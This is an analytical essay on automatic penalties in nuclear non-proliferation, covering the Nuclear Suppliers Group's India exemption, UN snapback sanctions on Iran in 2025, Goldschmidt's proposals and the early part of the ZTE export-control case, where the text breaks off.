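At Warsaw in 1992, the members agreed to make new exports of nuclear material, reactors and other specialised nuclear equipment only to countries with full-scope safeguards, unless the buyer was a recognised nuclear-weapon state. Canada had announced the same condition in 1976, and the United States had written it into law in 1978. The NPT recognises only countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1967 as nuclear-weapon states, so India had to meet the condition despite having the bomb. India refused and lost access to most nuclear trade.

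The Group grandfathered agreements and contracts drawn up by 3 April 1992. For governments that adopted the guidelines later, the exemption covers agreements made before the day they adopted them. Suppliers must still ensure that the IAEA inspects whatever they deliver under an old agreement, and they promised to work towards full-scope inspection as early as possible.

Russia relied on this clause to build two reactors at Kudankulam in southern India, under an agreement that the Soviet Union had signed in 1988. China, which joined the Group in 2004, applied the clause more broadly when it later sold Pakistan more reactors for the Chashma power station. It said an earlier cooperation agreement covered them, which the United States disputed. The clause applies to "agreements or contracts" without specifying how detailed an agreement must be, so a general promise of cooperation may exempt reactors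 that nobody had planned at the time. Grandfathering did spare the suppliers the trouble the United States had at Tarapur, where new conditions on an old contract gave India grounds to claim a breach. A closed list of projects or an expiry date would have protected buyers who had relied on the old terms without leaving the exemption open for decades.

The rules also allow a supplier, in exceptional cases, to export to a country without full-scope safeguards if the supplier considers the goods essential for the safe operation of an existing plant under inspection. Russia cited safety when it sent fuel to Tarapur in 2001, over the objections of most other members. Their objections were reasonable, because a reactor that runs out of fuel simply shuts down.

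### What the guidelines ask of suppliers after a breach

The procedure for breaches was in paragraph 16 of the guidelines in 2008. It is in paragraph 17 of the 2016 version, published as the IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016), and a Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) presentation still lists consultations under that number.

| Event | What suppliers should do |
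|---|---|
| One or more suppliers believe that a buyer has broken its undertakings, for example by exploding a device or ending inspection illegally | Consult promptly to establish what happened and how serious it is, and consider suspending transfers meanwhile. Then agree on a response, which could include termination |
| The IAEA reports that a buyer is in breach of its safeguards agreement | Consider suspending transfers while the IAEA investigates |
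| The IAEA board finds non-compliance, demands specific corrective steps, or decides that the agency cannot verify that no material has gone missing | Support suspension, and meet within a month to compare national policies and decide on a response |

The paragraph contains two firm commitments. While consultations continue, suppliers "will not act" in a way that could prejudice measures that others may take, which presumably means that one supplier should not sign a new contract while the rest hold back. They will also meet within a month of a decision by the IAEA board. The wording is weaker for every step that would stop a delivery. Suppliers "should consider" suspending, "should agree" on a response, or "support" a suspension, responsibility for which rests with national governments or the UN Security Council.

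The second event in the table covers only serious breaches "of proliferation concern". The guidelines don't define "serious", so each government can decide whether a case like South Korea's milligrams of uranium qualifies. This reduces the risk that a supplier stops a country's reactor fuel over a small lapse, but it also makes it easier for a supplier that wants to keep selling to argue that a breach wasn't serious.

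Suspension after a board finding does not apply to goods supplied under the safety exception, but that exception covers only countries without full-scope safeguards. South Korea, which had accepted full-scope safeguards and depended on nuclear power, would have had to rely on its suppliers' discretion to keep its reactors running, whereas India's Tarapur plant had a written exemption. It would make more sense to protect the safe running of inspected reactors in both kinds of country. Paragraph 17 also sets no terms for resuming supply.

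### Why suspension is not automatic

The suspension procedure comes from the Group's meeting in Oslo on 23 and 24 June 2005. Officials who spoke anonymously to Arms Control Today for *No Consensus on Nuclear Supply Rules* described broad support for halting nuclear exports to countries found in non-compliance. Russia insisted that the halt not be automatic.

Russia also resisted a second American proposal at that meeting, which would have barred enrichment and reprocessing exports to any country to which several members had refused to supply dual-use goods. The target was Iran, since a dozen suppliers had turned down 45 Iranian requests. Russia replied that other governments' refusals should not bind its trade decisions. Under the 2016 guidelines, such refusals are a reason for restraint but do not bar a sale.

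Other members wanted to protect their own customers and nuclear programmes. Argentina and Brazil opposed making the Additional Protocol a condition of nuclear trade because neither had concluded one. France and Russia opposed it because they hoped to sell to India, which was then refusing to negotiate a protocol. Because every member has a veto, the Group can adopt an automatic penalty only if each supplier accepts losing the customers the penalty is likely to affect.

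### How the Group exempted India

In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh agreed to open civilian nuclear trade between their countries. Congress passed the Hyde Act in December 2006 to allow an exception for India in American law, and the two governments agreed on the text of a cooperation agreement in July 2007. India would separate its civilian and military plants and put the civilian ones under inspection. The IAEA board approved the inspection agreement on 1 August 2008. The remaining obstacle was the Group's full-scope condition.

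The draft exemption that the United States proposed in August 2008 had no clause cutting off supplies if India conducted a nuclear test. In *All Eyes on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, Squassoni (2008) found this ironic, because an Indian test had led to the Group's creation. She added that if India was serious about its moratorium on tests, it should not object to such a clause. At a meeting in August, members proposed more than fifty amendments. Arms Control Wonk's *NSG Exemption (Take 2)* (2008) compares the drafts word by word and shows that the main additions to the revised draft concerned consultation and the exchange of information.

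The Group met again in Vienna on 4 September. Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the demand for nuclear trade to end if India tested a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They also wanted a ban on selling India enrichment and reprocessing technology. India insisted on a "clean" exemption, and the Bush administration pressed members not to add restrictions. *Atomic Club Votes to End Restrictions on India*, a press report from that weekend, states that Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice made at least two dozen calls in two days.

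*NSG Waiver for India* (Srivastava, 2008) reports that only seven countries were still holding out by the end of the first day. On the second day India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, publicly repeated India's commitment to its moratorium on nuclear testing. The talks went on until 2:30 a.m., and the automatic cut-off was the main unresolved point. Accounts differ on which countries agreed last. The Arms Control Association names Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, while Srivastava writes that New Zealand accepted earlier and that China reportedly encouraged the other two to hold out. Bush then reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao, the Chinese delegation stayed away on the third day, and the German chair announced a consensus.

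In its statement of 6 September, the Nuclear Suppliers Group (2008) lists steps that India had "voluntarily taken", including its moratorium on nuclear testing. Based on these commitments, members may sell India nuclear goods for its inspected civilian plants. If any member considers that "circumstances have arisen which require consultations", the members will meet and follow the group's ordinary procedure for breaches. The statement mentions testing only in the list of India's commitments and sets no penalty for it.

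This wording let each side claim the outcome it wanted. The Indian Embassy (2008) in Washington published an official statement welcoming a "clean waiver". New Zealand declared that it expected the exemption to become "null and void" if India tested. Japan called ending trade the "logical consequence" of a test, and most of the other national statements made the same point, according to Kimball (2008) of the Arms Control Association. Lewis (2008), founder of the Arms Control Wonk blog, wrote that one of the two sides had to be wrong and that he was "not eager to find out which".

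Who would hold the veto depends on which reading is correct. If a test cancels the exemption, the full-scope condition applies to India again, and a supplier that wants to keep selling needs every other member to agree to a new exemption. If the exemption survives, a joint cut-off needs every member's agreement, so a single government can block it. India's reading fits the text better, because a meeting to decide on a response would have little purpose if the exemption had already lapsed. On either reading, any member can stop its own exports immediately.

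### What American law and the US-India agreement add

American law is much closer to an automatic cut-off. According to the Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Nuclear Agreement with India*, an Indian detonation would trigger section 106 of the Hyde Act and end American nuclear cooperation and the promises about fuel. The president has to determine that India has tested, and the Arms Control Association notes that the president could intervene to keep trade going. India would also face the penalties of the detonation law again.

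Howard Berman, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wanted the Group to adopt conditions like those of the Hyde Act. The Group adopted none of them, as Squassoni (2008) complained in *Missed Opportunity*, so foreign suppliers could trade with India more freely than American ones. After another Indian nuclear test, American supply could therefore end and another country could take over, as happened in the dispute over Tarapur's fuel.

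The US-India agreement does not mention nuclear tests. Article 14 lets either government end the agreement by giving a year's notice and its reasons. According to Varadarajan (2007), an Indian journalist, the two governments would consult, but the agreement would end after the year whether or not they agreed. Srivastava overstates India's protection by describing a joint body that would decide whether a test merited termination. The United States could also suspend cooperation at once, which Chellaney (2007) objected to in *Text of U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Cooperation Accord Released*. In return, India got a promise that both governments would consider whether the circumstances arose from a "changed security environment" or from similar actions by other countries, but the United States would not have to accept India's reasons.

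India had also learned from Tarapur, and the agreement, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database (2007), provides for a strategic fuel reserve to guard against interruptions in supply over the lifetime of India's reactors. A buyer with a large enough reserve has little to fear from a fuel cut-off. The Bush administration told Congress that the fuel assurances were not meant to "insulate India against the consequences" of a test. But fuel delivered before a test would already be in India, as it was at Tarapur in 1980.

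The administration had asked for that answer to be kept confidential. Berman published it on 2 September, two days before the Vienna meeting, and Singh's opponents accused his government of having told Indians the opposite. Congress then approved the agreement, by 298 votes to 117 in the House and 86 to 13 in the Senate. Before its vote, the Senate rejected an amendment stating that American policy was to end nuclear trade if India tested. The amendment's opponents called it unnecessary, and Senator Richard Lugar said that if India resumed testing, "the 123 agreement is over" (Americans call such pacts 123 agreements). But Congress left the agreement itself vague about whether a test would end trade.

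### The 2011 rule on enrichment and reprocessing

In June 2011, at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, the Group adopted stricter criteria for exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology. A buyer must now belong to the NPT, comply fully with it, and not be the subject of an unresolved IAEA report of a serious breach. It also needs full-scope safeguards and either an Additional Protocol or, while that is pending, a regional inspection arrangement. The regional option suits Argentina and Brazil, which run a joint inspection agency and had opposed making the protocol a condition. As members of the Group, both countries had a veto, which India lacked because it was not a member.

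These criteria are the nearest thing in the guidelines to an automatic cut-off. Suppliers "should not authorise" a sale to a buyer that fails any of them, so an IAEA report of a serious breach is enough to block a sale while the board considers the report. Unlike under paragraph 17, the bar lifts if the board or the Security Council decides that there are adequate assurances about the buyer's programme. Strictness also does less harm here, because withholding a new enrichment plant does not cut off anyone's electricity. Such a plant could also bring a buyer much closer to a bomb than reactor fuel would.

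The Hindu (2011) described the decision to require NPT membership as tearing up the 2008 bargain. The requirement seemed to target only India, because the other countries outside the NPT already could not buy nuclear goods. Indian officials had called the proposal a "rollback" when they saw it in November 2008. Singh had promised parliament in 2006 that India would put its plants under inspection only after other countries had lifted all restrictions. The United States said the new rule did not detract from the exemption at all.

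The American answer is right about the text of the 2008 statement, which made sales to India subject to the rest of the guidelines "as revised" and kept enrichment and reprocessing exports under the paragraphs that the Group later rewrote. India also had warning, because members were already discussing NPT membership as a criterion before they granted the exemption. In 2008 the United States even used the expected rule to persuade other members not to insist on a specific ban. India also lost little in practice. Ireland said in 2008 that it understood from other members that none of them intended to sell India this technology.

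India still has a fair complaint. It had accepted permanent inspection of its civilian plants in exchange for access, and the Group narrowed that access less than three years later without accusing India of anything. A clause allowing future revisions makes retroactive tightening lawful, but it does not reassure a buyer that the rest of the bargain will last. Writing the ban into the 2008 exemption, as the six governments had asked, would have been fairer.

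### Whether the exemption weakened deterrence

Kimball called the exemption a "nonproliferation disaster". India had neither joined the NPT nor signed the test-ban treaty, was still producing material for bombs, and had given only political promises in return. Other countries could conclude that suppliers eventually forgive a government that builds a bomb and waits. Kimball also expected imported fuel to free India's scarce domestic uranium for weapons, and Pakistan to respond by building more weapons. Squassoni expected India to exploit the differences between its suppliers because they had not publicly agreed on the consequences of a nuclear test.

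Supporters compared the exemption with what India had accepted before. Srivastava wrote that 14 of India's 22 operating power reactors would come under permanent inspection, and expected the share of all facilities under inspection to reach about 90% as India built new plants. India also brought its export controls into line with the Group's. Phil Goff, the New Zealand minister who had sought an immediate halt to trade after a test, defended the compromise his government had just accepted, saying it would strengthen non-proliferation overall (RNZ, *Government defends Indian nuclear deal*, 2008).

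By 1998 India had almost no foreign nuclear supply left to lose. Trade under the exemption gives India something to lose, which raises L in the formula for deterrence even if the penalty becomes less certain. Suppose that before the exemption, a test was certain to lead to a cut-off, and India would have lost 2. After several years of trade, India would lose 20, but the chance of a cut-off after a test is only 50%. A test is almost certain to be detected, so the expected loss rises from 2 to 10. An automatic clause would have raised it to 20. On these invented figures, the exemption strengthens deterrence against another Indian test, but by less than half as much as an automatic clause would have.

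Much of the argument therefore depends on whether India would have accepted an automatic clause. It fought hard against one, and Singh had already risked his coalition over the deal. But India went ahead knowing that American law required a cut-off after a nuclear test. It seems to have been willing to accept another government's penalty as long as it did not have to endorse it. India might have accepted a precise statement made by the suppliers alone, but the United States lobbied against one, so the option was never tried.

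The figure for L is also uncertain. Tellis (2023), in *Completing the U.S.-India Civil Nuclear Agreement*, was still urging Washington to change its policy and India to amend its nuclear liability law so that the deal could fulfil its promise. If the United States alone cut off supplies, India would therefore lose less American business than the negotiators had imagined. It would lose more if Russia, France and its uranium suppliers joined in. Without imported uranium, India would again have to divide its own supply between power stations and bombs, so the shortage that worried Kimball also gives a joint cut-off some force.

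India has kept to its moratorium since the exemption, but it had also done so for the ten years before, so this is weak evidence that trade is the reason. The effect on other countries is harder to measure and probably less favourable. A government considering building a bomb could see that India had faced a heavy penalty of 34 years of isolation, but also that the isolation ended without India giving up any weapons.

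### What another Indian test would trigger now

The question became more pressing on 29 October 2025, when President Trump announced on social media that he was ordering nuclear testing to resume. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) judged the threat to the moratorium on explosive tests to be the highest in decades. Some Indian commentators began to ask whether India should test too, mainly to check designs it had tried only in 1998.

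The Wire argued that an American test would let India cite its "changed security environment" under Article 14. *US nuclear testing and India's options*, from the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian research institute, goes further and treats Article 14 as allowing India to test. That overstates the provision, which only requires reasons to be taken into account. The paper also accepts that a test would expose India's inspected civilian programme, and that the Group or its leading members could impose sanctions. South Asian Voices (2025) likewise warned that India could not test without risking sanctions and going back on its commitments under the American deal. Another article from the institute, ORF (2025), lists the Group's exemption among the diplomatic reasons for restraint. The Indian debate therefore still treats the exemption as something a test would put at risk, although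 the exemption contains no penalty.

If India did test, any member of the Group could call for consultations, and each would be expected to consider suspending supplies in the meantime. New Zealand and Japan would find it hard to justify continued trade after what they said in 2008. Russia, which has built reactors at Kudankulam, could keep selling and block a joint decision. If the United States had tested first, it would also struggle to persuade others to punish India for following, though American law would still apply its penalties for a detonation to India.

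## The automatic return of UN sanctions on Iran in 2025

The six governments that wanted an automatic penalty for India in 2008 failed to get one because the Nuclear Suppliers Group decides by consensus. Similarly, any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto a resolution. The council nevertheless agreed unanimously in July 2015 on an automatic penalty for Iran, known as "snapback". The penalty took effect in September 2025 over the objections of Russia and China. A year later, both governments still denied that the sanctions had been restored.

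### How snapback worked

Between 2006 and 2010 the Security Council adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, four of which imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran agreed with the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union to accept strict limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. Resolution 2231 endorsed this agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), and lifted the old sanctions, but also set out how they could return. The resolution's text is in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

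1. A participating government notifies the council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance" of the agreement.
2. Within thirty days, the council votes on a draft resolution to keep the old sanctions lifted. If no member submits one within ten days, the council's president must.
3. If the council does not adopt the draft, the old resolutions apply again from midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.
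4. The government that gave notice can stop the process before then by reporting that the issue has been resolved.

In the second step, the council votes on whether to continue the sanctions relief. One permanent member can end the relief by vetoing the draft, and the others can't use their vetoes to save it. Normally, a member would propose new sanctions and one permanent member could block them. Some diplomats called this change "reversing the power of the veto", according to Sievers and Daws (2020) in *Action initiated by three European countries on Iran’s nuclear programme*. They add that a draft also fails if fewer than nine of the fifteen members support it, so the sanctions can return without a veto.

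Russia and China accepted the automatic-return mechanism for one country and a limited time. The resolution says that the agreement sets no precedent for other countries. The resolution was due to expire on 18 October 2025, when the sanctions relief would have become permanent.

A participant in the deal could start the process if it believed Iran had committed a serious violation, and no independent body had to confirm this. The Security Council promised only to consider the views of the governments involved and any opinion from an advisory board. This made the return of sanctions hard to block, but it gave Iran little formal protection against a mistaken accusation.

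### What the restored sanctions cover

The old resolutions prohibit every country from supplying Iran with goods that could contribute to enrichment, reprocessing, heavy-water work or missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. They impose an arms embargo and require Iran to stop enriching uranium. NUFDI's *E3 Prepared to Trigger Snapback by End of August*, a briefing from an Iranian opposition group, also lists travel bans and asset freezes on named people and a ban on testing nuclear-capable missiles.

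The restored sanctions still allow some nuclear supplies. Resolution 1737, the first to impose sanctions, exempts equipment and fuel for light-water reactors, so Russia could keep supplying Iran's power station at Bushehr. Resolution 2231 preserves three further exceptions after snapback. Participants may help Iran modernise its Arak reactor to an agreed design, convert part of its Fordow enrichment plant to make stable isotopes, and exchange surplus enriched uranium for natural uranium. All three were meant to move Iran further from a bomb, so banning them would have worked against the purpose of the sanctions.

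Resolution 2231 exempts contracts signed before the sanctions return only if they are consistent with both the JCPOA and the old resolutions. A company that agreed during the years of sanctions relief to sell something the old resolutions prohibit would therefore seem to get no exemption. The resolution also protects past business from penalties, but on the same condition.

### The American attempt in 2020

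The United States left the JCPOA in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. In August 2020 it tried to start snapback anyway. The United States argued, in a letter that the United Nations (2020) circulated, that Resolution 2231 gave it a fixed right to do so, which leaving a non-binding political agreement could not remove. The resolution does list the United States among the participants. John Bolton, a former American national security adviser, had raised the same argument in January, and European governments had replied that a government that had left the agreement was no longer a participant.

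Most of the council's members rejected the American notice, and its presidents took no action on it. The United States announced in September 2020 that the sanctions had returned, but few other governments agreed, and the Biden administration withdrew the claim in February 2021. These members stopped the sanctions by refusing to treat the notice as valid, without needing a vote against the sanctions. Russia and China tried this again in 2025, with less support.

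### The European notice of August 2025

Iran announced in May 2019 that it would stop honouring some of its commitments. France, Germany and the United Kingdom, known as the E3, referred its breaches to the agreement's dispute procedure in January 2020, then agreed to extend the talks without a deadline. They did not give notice under Resolution 2231 until 28 August 2025. Their diplomats forwarded a letter from the three foreign ministers setting out the grounds (Beutin, Dharmadhikari and Woodward, 2025, *Lettre datée du 28 août 2025, adressée au Secrétaire général*).

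| Subject | Commitment | What the E3 cited |
|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | 300 kg, enriched to no more than 3.67% | 8,413 kg in May 2025, some of it enriched to 60% |
| Fordow | No enrichment | Enrichment resumed in 2019, later reaching 60% |
| Heavy water | 130 tonnes | 132.7 tonnes in February 2020; inspectors later lost track of the stock |
| Inspection | Monitoring under the JCPOA and the Additional Protocol | Iran had stopped both |

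The stockpile was more than 28 times the limit. It included 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, over nine times the amount the IAEA thinks might be enough to make a bomb. The ministers wrote that no other country without nuclear weapons was producing uranium enriched to that level, and that it had no credible civilian use.

Most of these breaches were years old, so the deadline better explains why the E3 acted that August. The E3 had to give notice by about the middle of September for the thirty days to run out before Resolution 2231 expired. An expiry date can therefore force governments to make a decision they have put off, even when the timing is bad for diplomacy. In this case, the notice came two months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

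The E3 had offered to extend the resolution if Iran cooperated with inspectors again, addressed concerns about its uranium and returned to serious talks. Iran and the IAEA signed an agreement on inspections in Cairo on 9 September, but the British representative told the council ten days later that Iran had not yet taken the steps required.

On 19 September the council voted on whether to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even without opposition from a permanent member. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the agreement and the resolution to 18 April 2026 failed with the same totals, according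 to the United Nations' *Security Council fails to adopt resolution extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025). The sanctions returned on the evening of 27 September, New York time.

### Whether the notice was valid

Russia rejected the notice the next day. In *Letter dated 29 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, Polyanskiy (2025) passed on the Russian foreign ministry's two main arguments: that the E3 had gone to the Security Council without completing the JCPOA's dispute procedure, and that they had lost the right to use the resolution by breaking it themselves. The ministry said they had complied with American sanctions and kept some of their own restrictions past October 2023, when the agreement required those restrictions to end.

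Russia denies that anyone ever activated the dispute procedure. The E3 point out that the agreement's coordinator, a European Union official, acknowledged their referral in 2020 and that a meeting followed that February. The E3's account has better documentary support, but they may not need to prove a referral at all. Resolution 2231 "encourages" participants to use the agreement's procedures, but its paragraph on snapback requires only a notice from a participant. Another legal argument that the United Nations (2025) circulated treats a referral as the starting point, which fits the order of steps in the JCPOA better than it fits the wording of the resolution.

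Russia's second argument has the same problem, because the resolution doesn't require the government giving notice to have kept its own commitments. The argument is stronger as a complaint about fairness. China told the council that the American withdrawal had denied Iran the economic benefits it was promised and left it no choice but to scale back its compliance. The withdrawal helps explain Iran's first breaches, but it is a weak justification for enriching uranium to 60%.

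In 2020 the United States relied on the resolution's literal wording and the Europeans looked beyond it, but in 2025 the E3 benefited from a literal reading. The cases differ because the E3 were still in the agreement, unlike the United States in 2020. A precise definition of "participant" and a clear statement of whether the dispute procedure had to come first would have removed the best arguments on both occasions.

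### Sanctions without a working committee

UN staff treated the sanctions as restored and put the list of sanctioned people and organisations back online. The European Union and the United Kingdom brought back their own sanctions within days. China and Russia maintain that the sanctions never returned and that the council's work on the Iranian nuclear issue ended on 18 October 2025.

That position has mattered most in the 1737 Committee, the group of council members that oversees the sanctions. The committee normally decides by consensus, and snapback changed only the vote that restored the sanctions. China and Russia could therefore still stop the committee from working, even though they could not prevent the sanctions from returning.

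The committee held no meetings between September 2025 and early June 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026). It considered thirteen requests for exemptions from asset freezes and objected to none. China and Russia answered each request by saying they did not recognise the committee. The committee approved neither an American update to the sanctions list nor the eight experts a UN official had nominated to investigate violations, apparently because China and Russia opposed both. It also could not agree on a report about its own activities.

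The council could still discuss the matter, because permanent members have no veto over procedural votes. In March 2026 it overruled Russia and China by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, and a vote in June had the same result. That month Liberia proposed that UN staff report on the sanctions until the committee could work again, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*. By September the committee still had no chair or experts. Russia's ambassador said his country would not allow anyone to reimpose sanctions on Iran "under any circumstances", according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026).

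According to an editorial from VOA, the US-funded broadcaster, the American government says that Russia went further and supplied Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026, in breach of the restored arms embargo. The panel that would normally investigate this accusation does not exist. Resolution 2231 made it easy to restore the legal duty to stop supplying Iran, but the suppliers most likely to continue supplying it were able to block the monitoring. The sanctions still had some effect, because they gave governments that wanted to restrict trade a legal basis for doing so and settled the UN staff's position.

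### What happened to inspections

Iran warned in 2015 that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop meeting its commitments, but by September 2025 it had already abandoned many of them. The United Kingdom's ambassador told the council in September 2026 that Iran had not given inspectors access to its nuclear sites since June 2025. By that account, inspectors lost access at the time of the bombing, two months before the E3 gave notice.

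Snapback may have made it harder to restore that access. Iran ended the Cairo agreement in November 2025, after the sanctions returned and the IAEA passed a new resolution demanding information about its uranium. In late February 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, and talks during an April ceasefire failed to settle the nuclear dispute. Because so many events could have affected access, nobody can tell how much Iran would have given if the sanctions had stayed lifted. On 9 September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, and the council remained divided over whether its existing sanctions applied.

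### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

Goldschmidt has long wanted the council to agree, before a crisis begins, on consequences that would apply to any country. His main example was the early handling of Iran. The IAEA reported Iran's failures in June 2003, but the council imposed no sanctions until December 2006. In *Averting Catastrophe*, Kittrie (2007) ranks the sanctions the council adopted then and in March 2007 among the weakest in its history. Goldschmidt thought that by the time the council ordered Iran to stop enriching uranium, it was too late to make Iran obey.

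*Priority Steps to Strengthen the Nonproliferation Regime* (Goldschmidt, 2007) proposed that a country the IAEA reports for non-compliance should have to suspend enrichment and reprocessing for a set period. Its power stations could keep running, with strong guarantees of fuel. Other countries could deliver nuclear material only if inspections would continue even if the buyer left the NPT. Under such a rule, South Korea's reactors would have kept their fuel in 2004, and the breach would still have gone on record.

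He later divided the proposal into stages. Goldschmidt, in *Safeguards Noncompliance*, would start with a country that fails to cooperate after a finding of non-compliance:

1. At the IAEA's request, the council gives inspectors temporary rights beyond those in the Additional Protocol.
2. If the IAEA cannot report full cooperation within sixty days, the council orders the country to suspend enrichment and reprocessing.
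3. If the country still refuses, the council tells all governments to end military cooperation with it, including arms supplies.

The last step would pressure the government while sparing ordinary people. Goldschmidt also wanted a second standing resolution for a country that leaves the NPT after a finding of non-compliance. The council would declare the withdrawal a threat to international peace, and the country would have to let the IAEA supervise the removal of nuclear material and equipment it had obtained under inspection.

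It isn't clear how automatic Goldschmidt's plan would be. He writes that the council would "automatically adopt" the resolution on inspection rights, but in 2007 he also assured permanent members that they could veto any resolution about a particular country. Russia could use that veto to stop the process at the first stage, but permanent members would have much less reason to accept a plan that took it away. Snapback avoids this problem because the penalty follows unless the council votes to prevent it, and a standing resolution could work the same way. But Russia and China agreed to that for one country, and their experience in 2025 gives them little reason to accept it for every future case.

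*The Promise and Problems of Security Council "Automaticity"* (Ford, 2009) raises a different objection, that automatic penalties would move the real decision from the Security Council to the IAEA's board. Christopher Ford, who had represented the United States at board meetings on Iran, thought the board was already so politicised that it took years to report Iran, and that higher stakes would make this worse. Goldschmidt answers that no board member has a veto and that a mild, predictable consequence would make it easier for the board to find a country in non-compliance. He argues that if his rule had been in force in 2003, the E3 would have had no reason to delay a referral in exchange for a voluntary suspension of enrichment. His answer is plausible, since the board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1 in 2005, although 12 members abstained. It is less convincing for the later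 stages of his rule, because a government voting on the first finding would know that it could lead to them.

Ford also worried about letting a country escape a penalty by correcting the breach that inspectors had found. A government could hide a plant, declare it only when caught, and keep using it. Goldschmidt's plan partly addresses this concern, because the extra inspections would continue until the IAEA concluded that the country was hiding nothing else. Ford supported the inspection powers and thought they were the part of the plan most likely to win approval. He was much more doubtful about a rival plan by Bennett Ramberg, another former State Department official, which would suspend all trade in the third week and lead to military action in the ninth.

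*Looking beyond Iran and North Korea* (Goldschmidt, 2011) argues for deciding early, behind a "veil of ignorance", because governments should find it easier to agree on fair rules when they do not know who will break them. But the permanent members already know who their allies are and can guess which of them might later need protection.

### Whether compliance brings relief

All these proposals aim to make punishment more certain. Miller, who credits American threats with deterring dependent countries, argued in 2019 that certainty is not enough. The country must also believe that it can avoid or end the penalty by complying. In CNAS's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), he described four cases in which the United States had damaged that belief:

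- Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but stayed under heavy sanctions, and the United States invaded in 2003.
- North Korea froze its plutonium programme for eight years while promised benefits arrived late. It also started a secret enrichment programme, and the United States abandoned the deal.
- Libya gave up its programme in 2003, and eight years later the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow its government.
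- Iran was keeping to the JCPOA when the United States left it in 2018.

Iran is the clearest case. North Korea had also behaved badly, and Libya received years of sanctions relief before an uprising unrelated to its nuclear programme. Other leaders could still conclude from Libya that giving up a weapons programme leaves them vulnerable.

Suppose, for example, that sanctions cost a country 40 and its weapons programme is worth 10 to it. If r is the chance that giving up the programme brings lasting relief from sanctions, the country gains by giving it up only when 40r is greater than 10, so r must exceed 25%. If its leaders also think that disarming would expose them to an attack with an expected loss of 10, r must exceed 50%. Doubling the cost of the sanctions brings the threshold back to 25%, but when r is close to zero, even very heavy sanctions give the country no reason to comply.

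Miller suggested that presidents consult Congress more closely before making a deal, so that a later government would be less likely to abandon it. He also proposed using export credits to deliver relief faster and giving nuclear restraint priority over other disputes. Consulting Congress might help most, although Congress can't bind a future president who is determined to leave.

Resolution 2231 contained an automatic reward, because the UN sanctions ended without another council vote once the IAEA reported that Iran had taken the agreed first steps. But whether or not Iran complied, the United States could restore its own sanctions, which deterred foreign banks and companies from trading with Iran. Snapback then restored the UN sanctions as well. Lifting them now would require a new council resolution, which the United States, the United Kingdom or France could veto even if inspectors reported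 that Iran had complied.

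## ZTE: a suspended cut-off imposed and lifted within three months

Snapback let one government restore penalties that the Security Council had written years earlier. US export officials can similarly penalize a company by activating a suspended denial order, which bars it from taking part in transactions in goods covered by US export rules. In April 2018 the Commerce Department activated such an order against ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and telecoms networks, and the company had to halt its main operations. Four weeks later President Trump announced that he was helping ZTE get back into business. The department lifted the ban on 13 July, after 89 days.

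### The 2017 settlement

Between January 2010 and March 2016, ZTE shipped $32 million of American network equipment to Iran and sent 283 shipments of phones to North Korea, according to TRT World's *US fines China's ZTE $1.2B for violating Iran, DPRK sanctions*. *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, an April 2018 ruling by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, describes a 2011 memorandum by ZTE's legal department on evading American export controls, which the chief executive approved. According to the order, ZTE falsely told American agents after the investigation began that it had stopped shipping to Iran in March 2012, and in early 2016 it formed a team to destroy or alter records of the later trade. Each member had to sign a secrecy agreement with a penalty of about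 $150,000.

In March 2017 ZTE admitted 380 violations, pleaded guilty to three criminal charges and accepted penalties of about $1.19 billion. It paid $892 million. The bureau suspended both the other $300 million and a seven-year denial order for seven years.

A suspended denial order works much like a suspended prison sentence. The agency sets a penalty but doesn't impose it as long as the company meets certain conditions. ZTE had to commit no further export violations, submit six audits and answer the bureau's questions truthfully. If it broke a condition, the bureau would notify it and consider its reply, and an official would then decide whether to claim the $300 million, activate a ban of up to seven years, or leave both penalties suspended. Because the conditions covered any violation of the export rules, however small, an automatic ban could have cut off one of the world's largest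 telecoms manufacturers over a paperwork error.

### False letters about discipline

In November 2016, while the investigation was still open, ZTE wrote to the American government about the employees it had punished or would soon punish. In a second letter in July 2017, ZTE confirmed that it had disciplined nine named people, most of whom American agents had wanted to interview. The two letters covered 39 employees in all.

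On 2 February 2018 the bureau asked for the current job, pay and bonuses of everyone named. ZTE's lawyers admitted in a call on 6 March that the letters contained false statements. ZTE had not sent the promised reprimands until about a month after the bureau's request. It had also paid 2016 bonuses to all but one of the employees concerned, although it had told the government that it would cut some of those bonuses by 30% to 50%.

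The bureau notified ZTE on 13 March that it proposed to activate the penalties. ZTE replied three days later, confirming the false statements but arguing that it could not have made them deliberately. It said it had no reason to risk another $300 million and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" to avoid sending some letters and reducing some bonuses. It asked the bureau to wait for an internal investigation.

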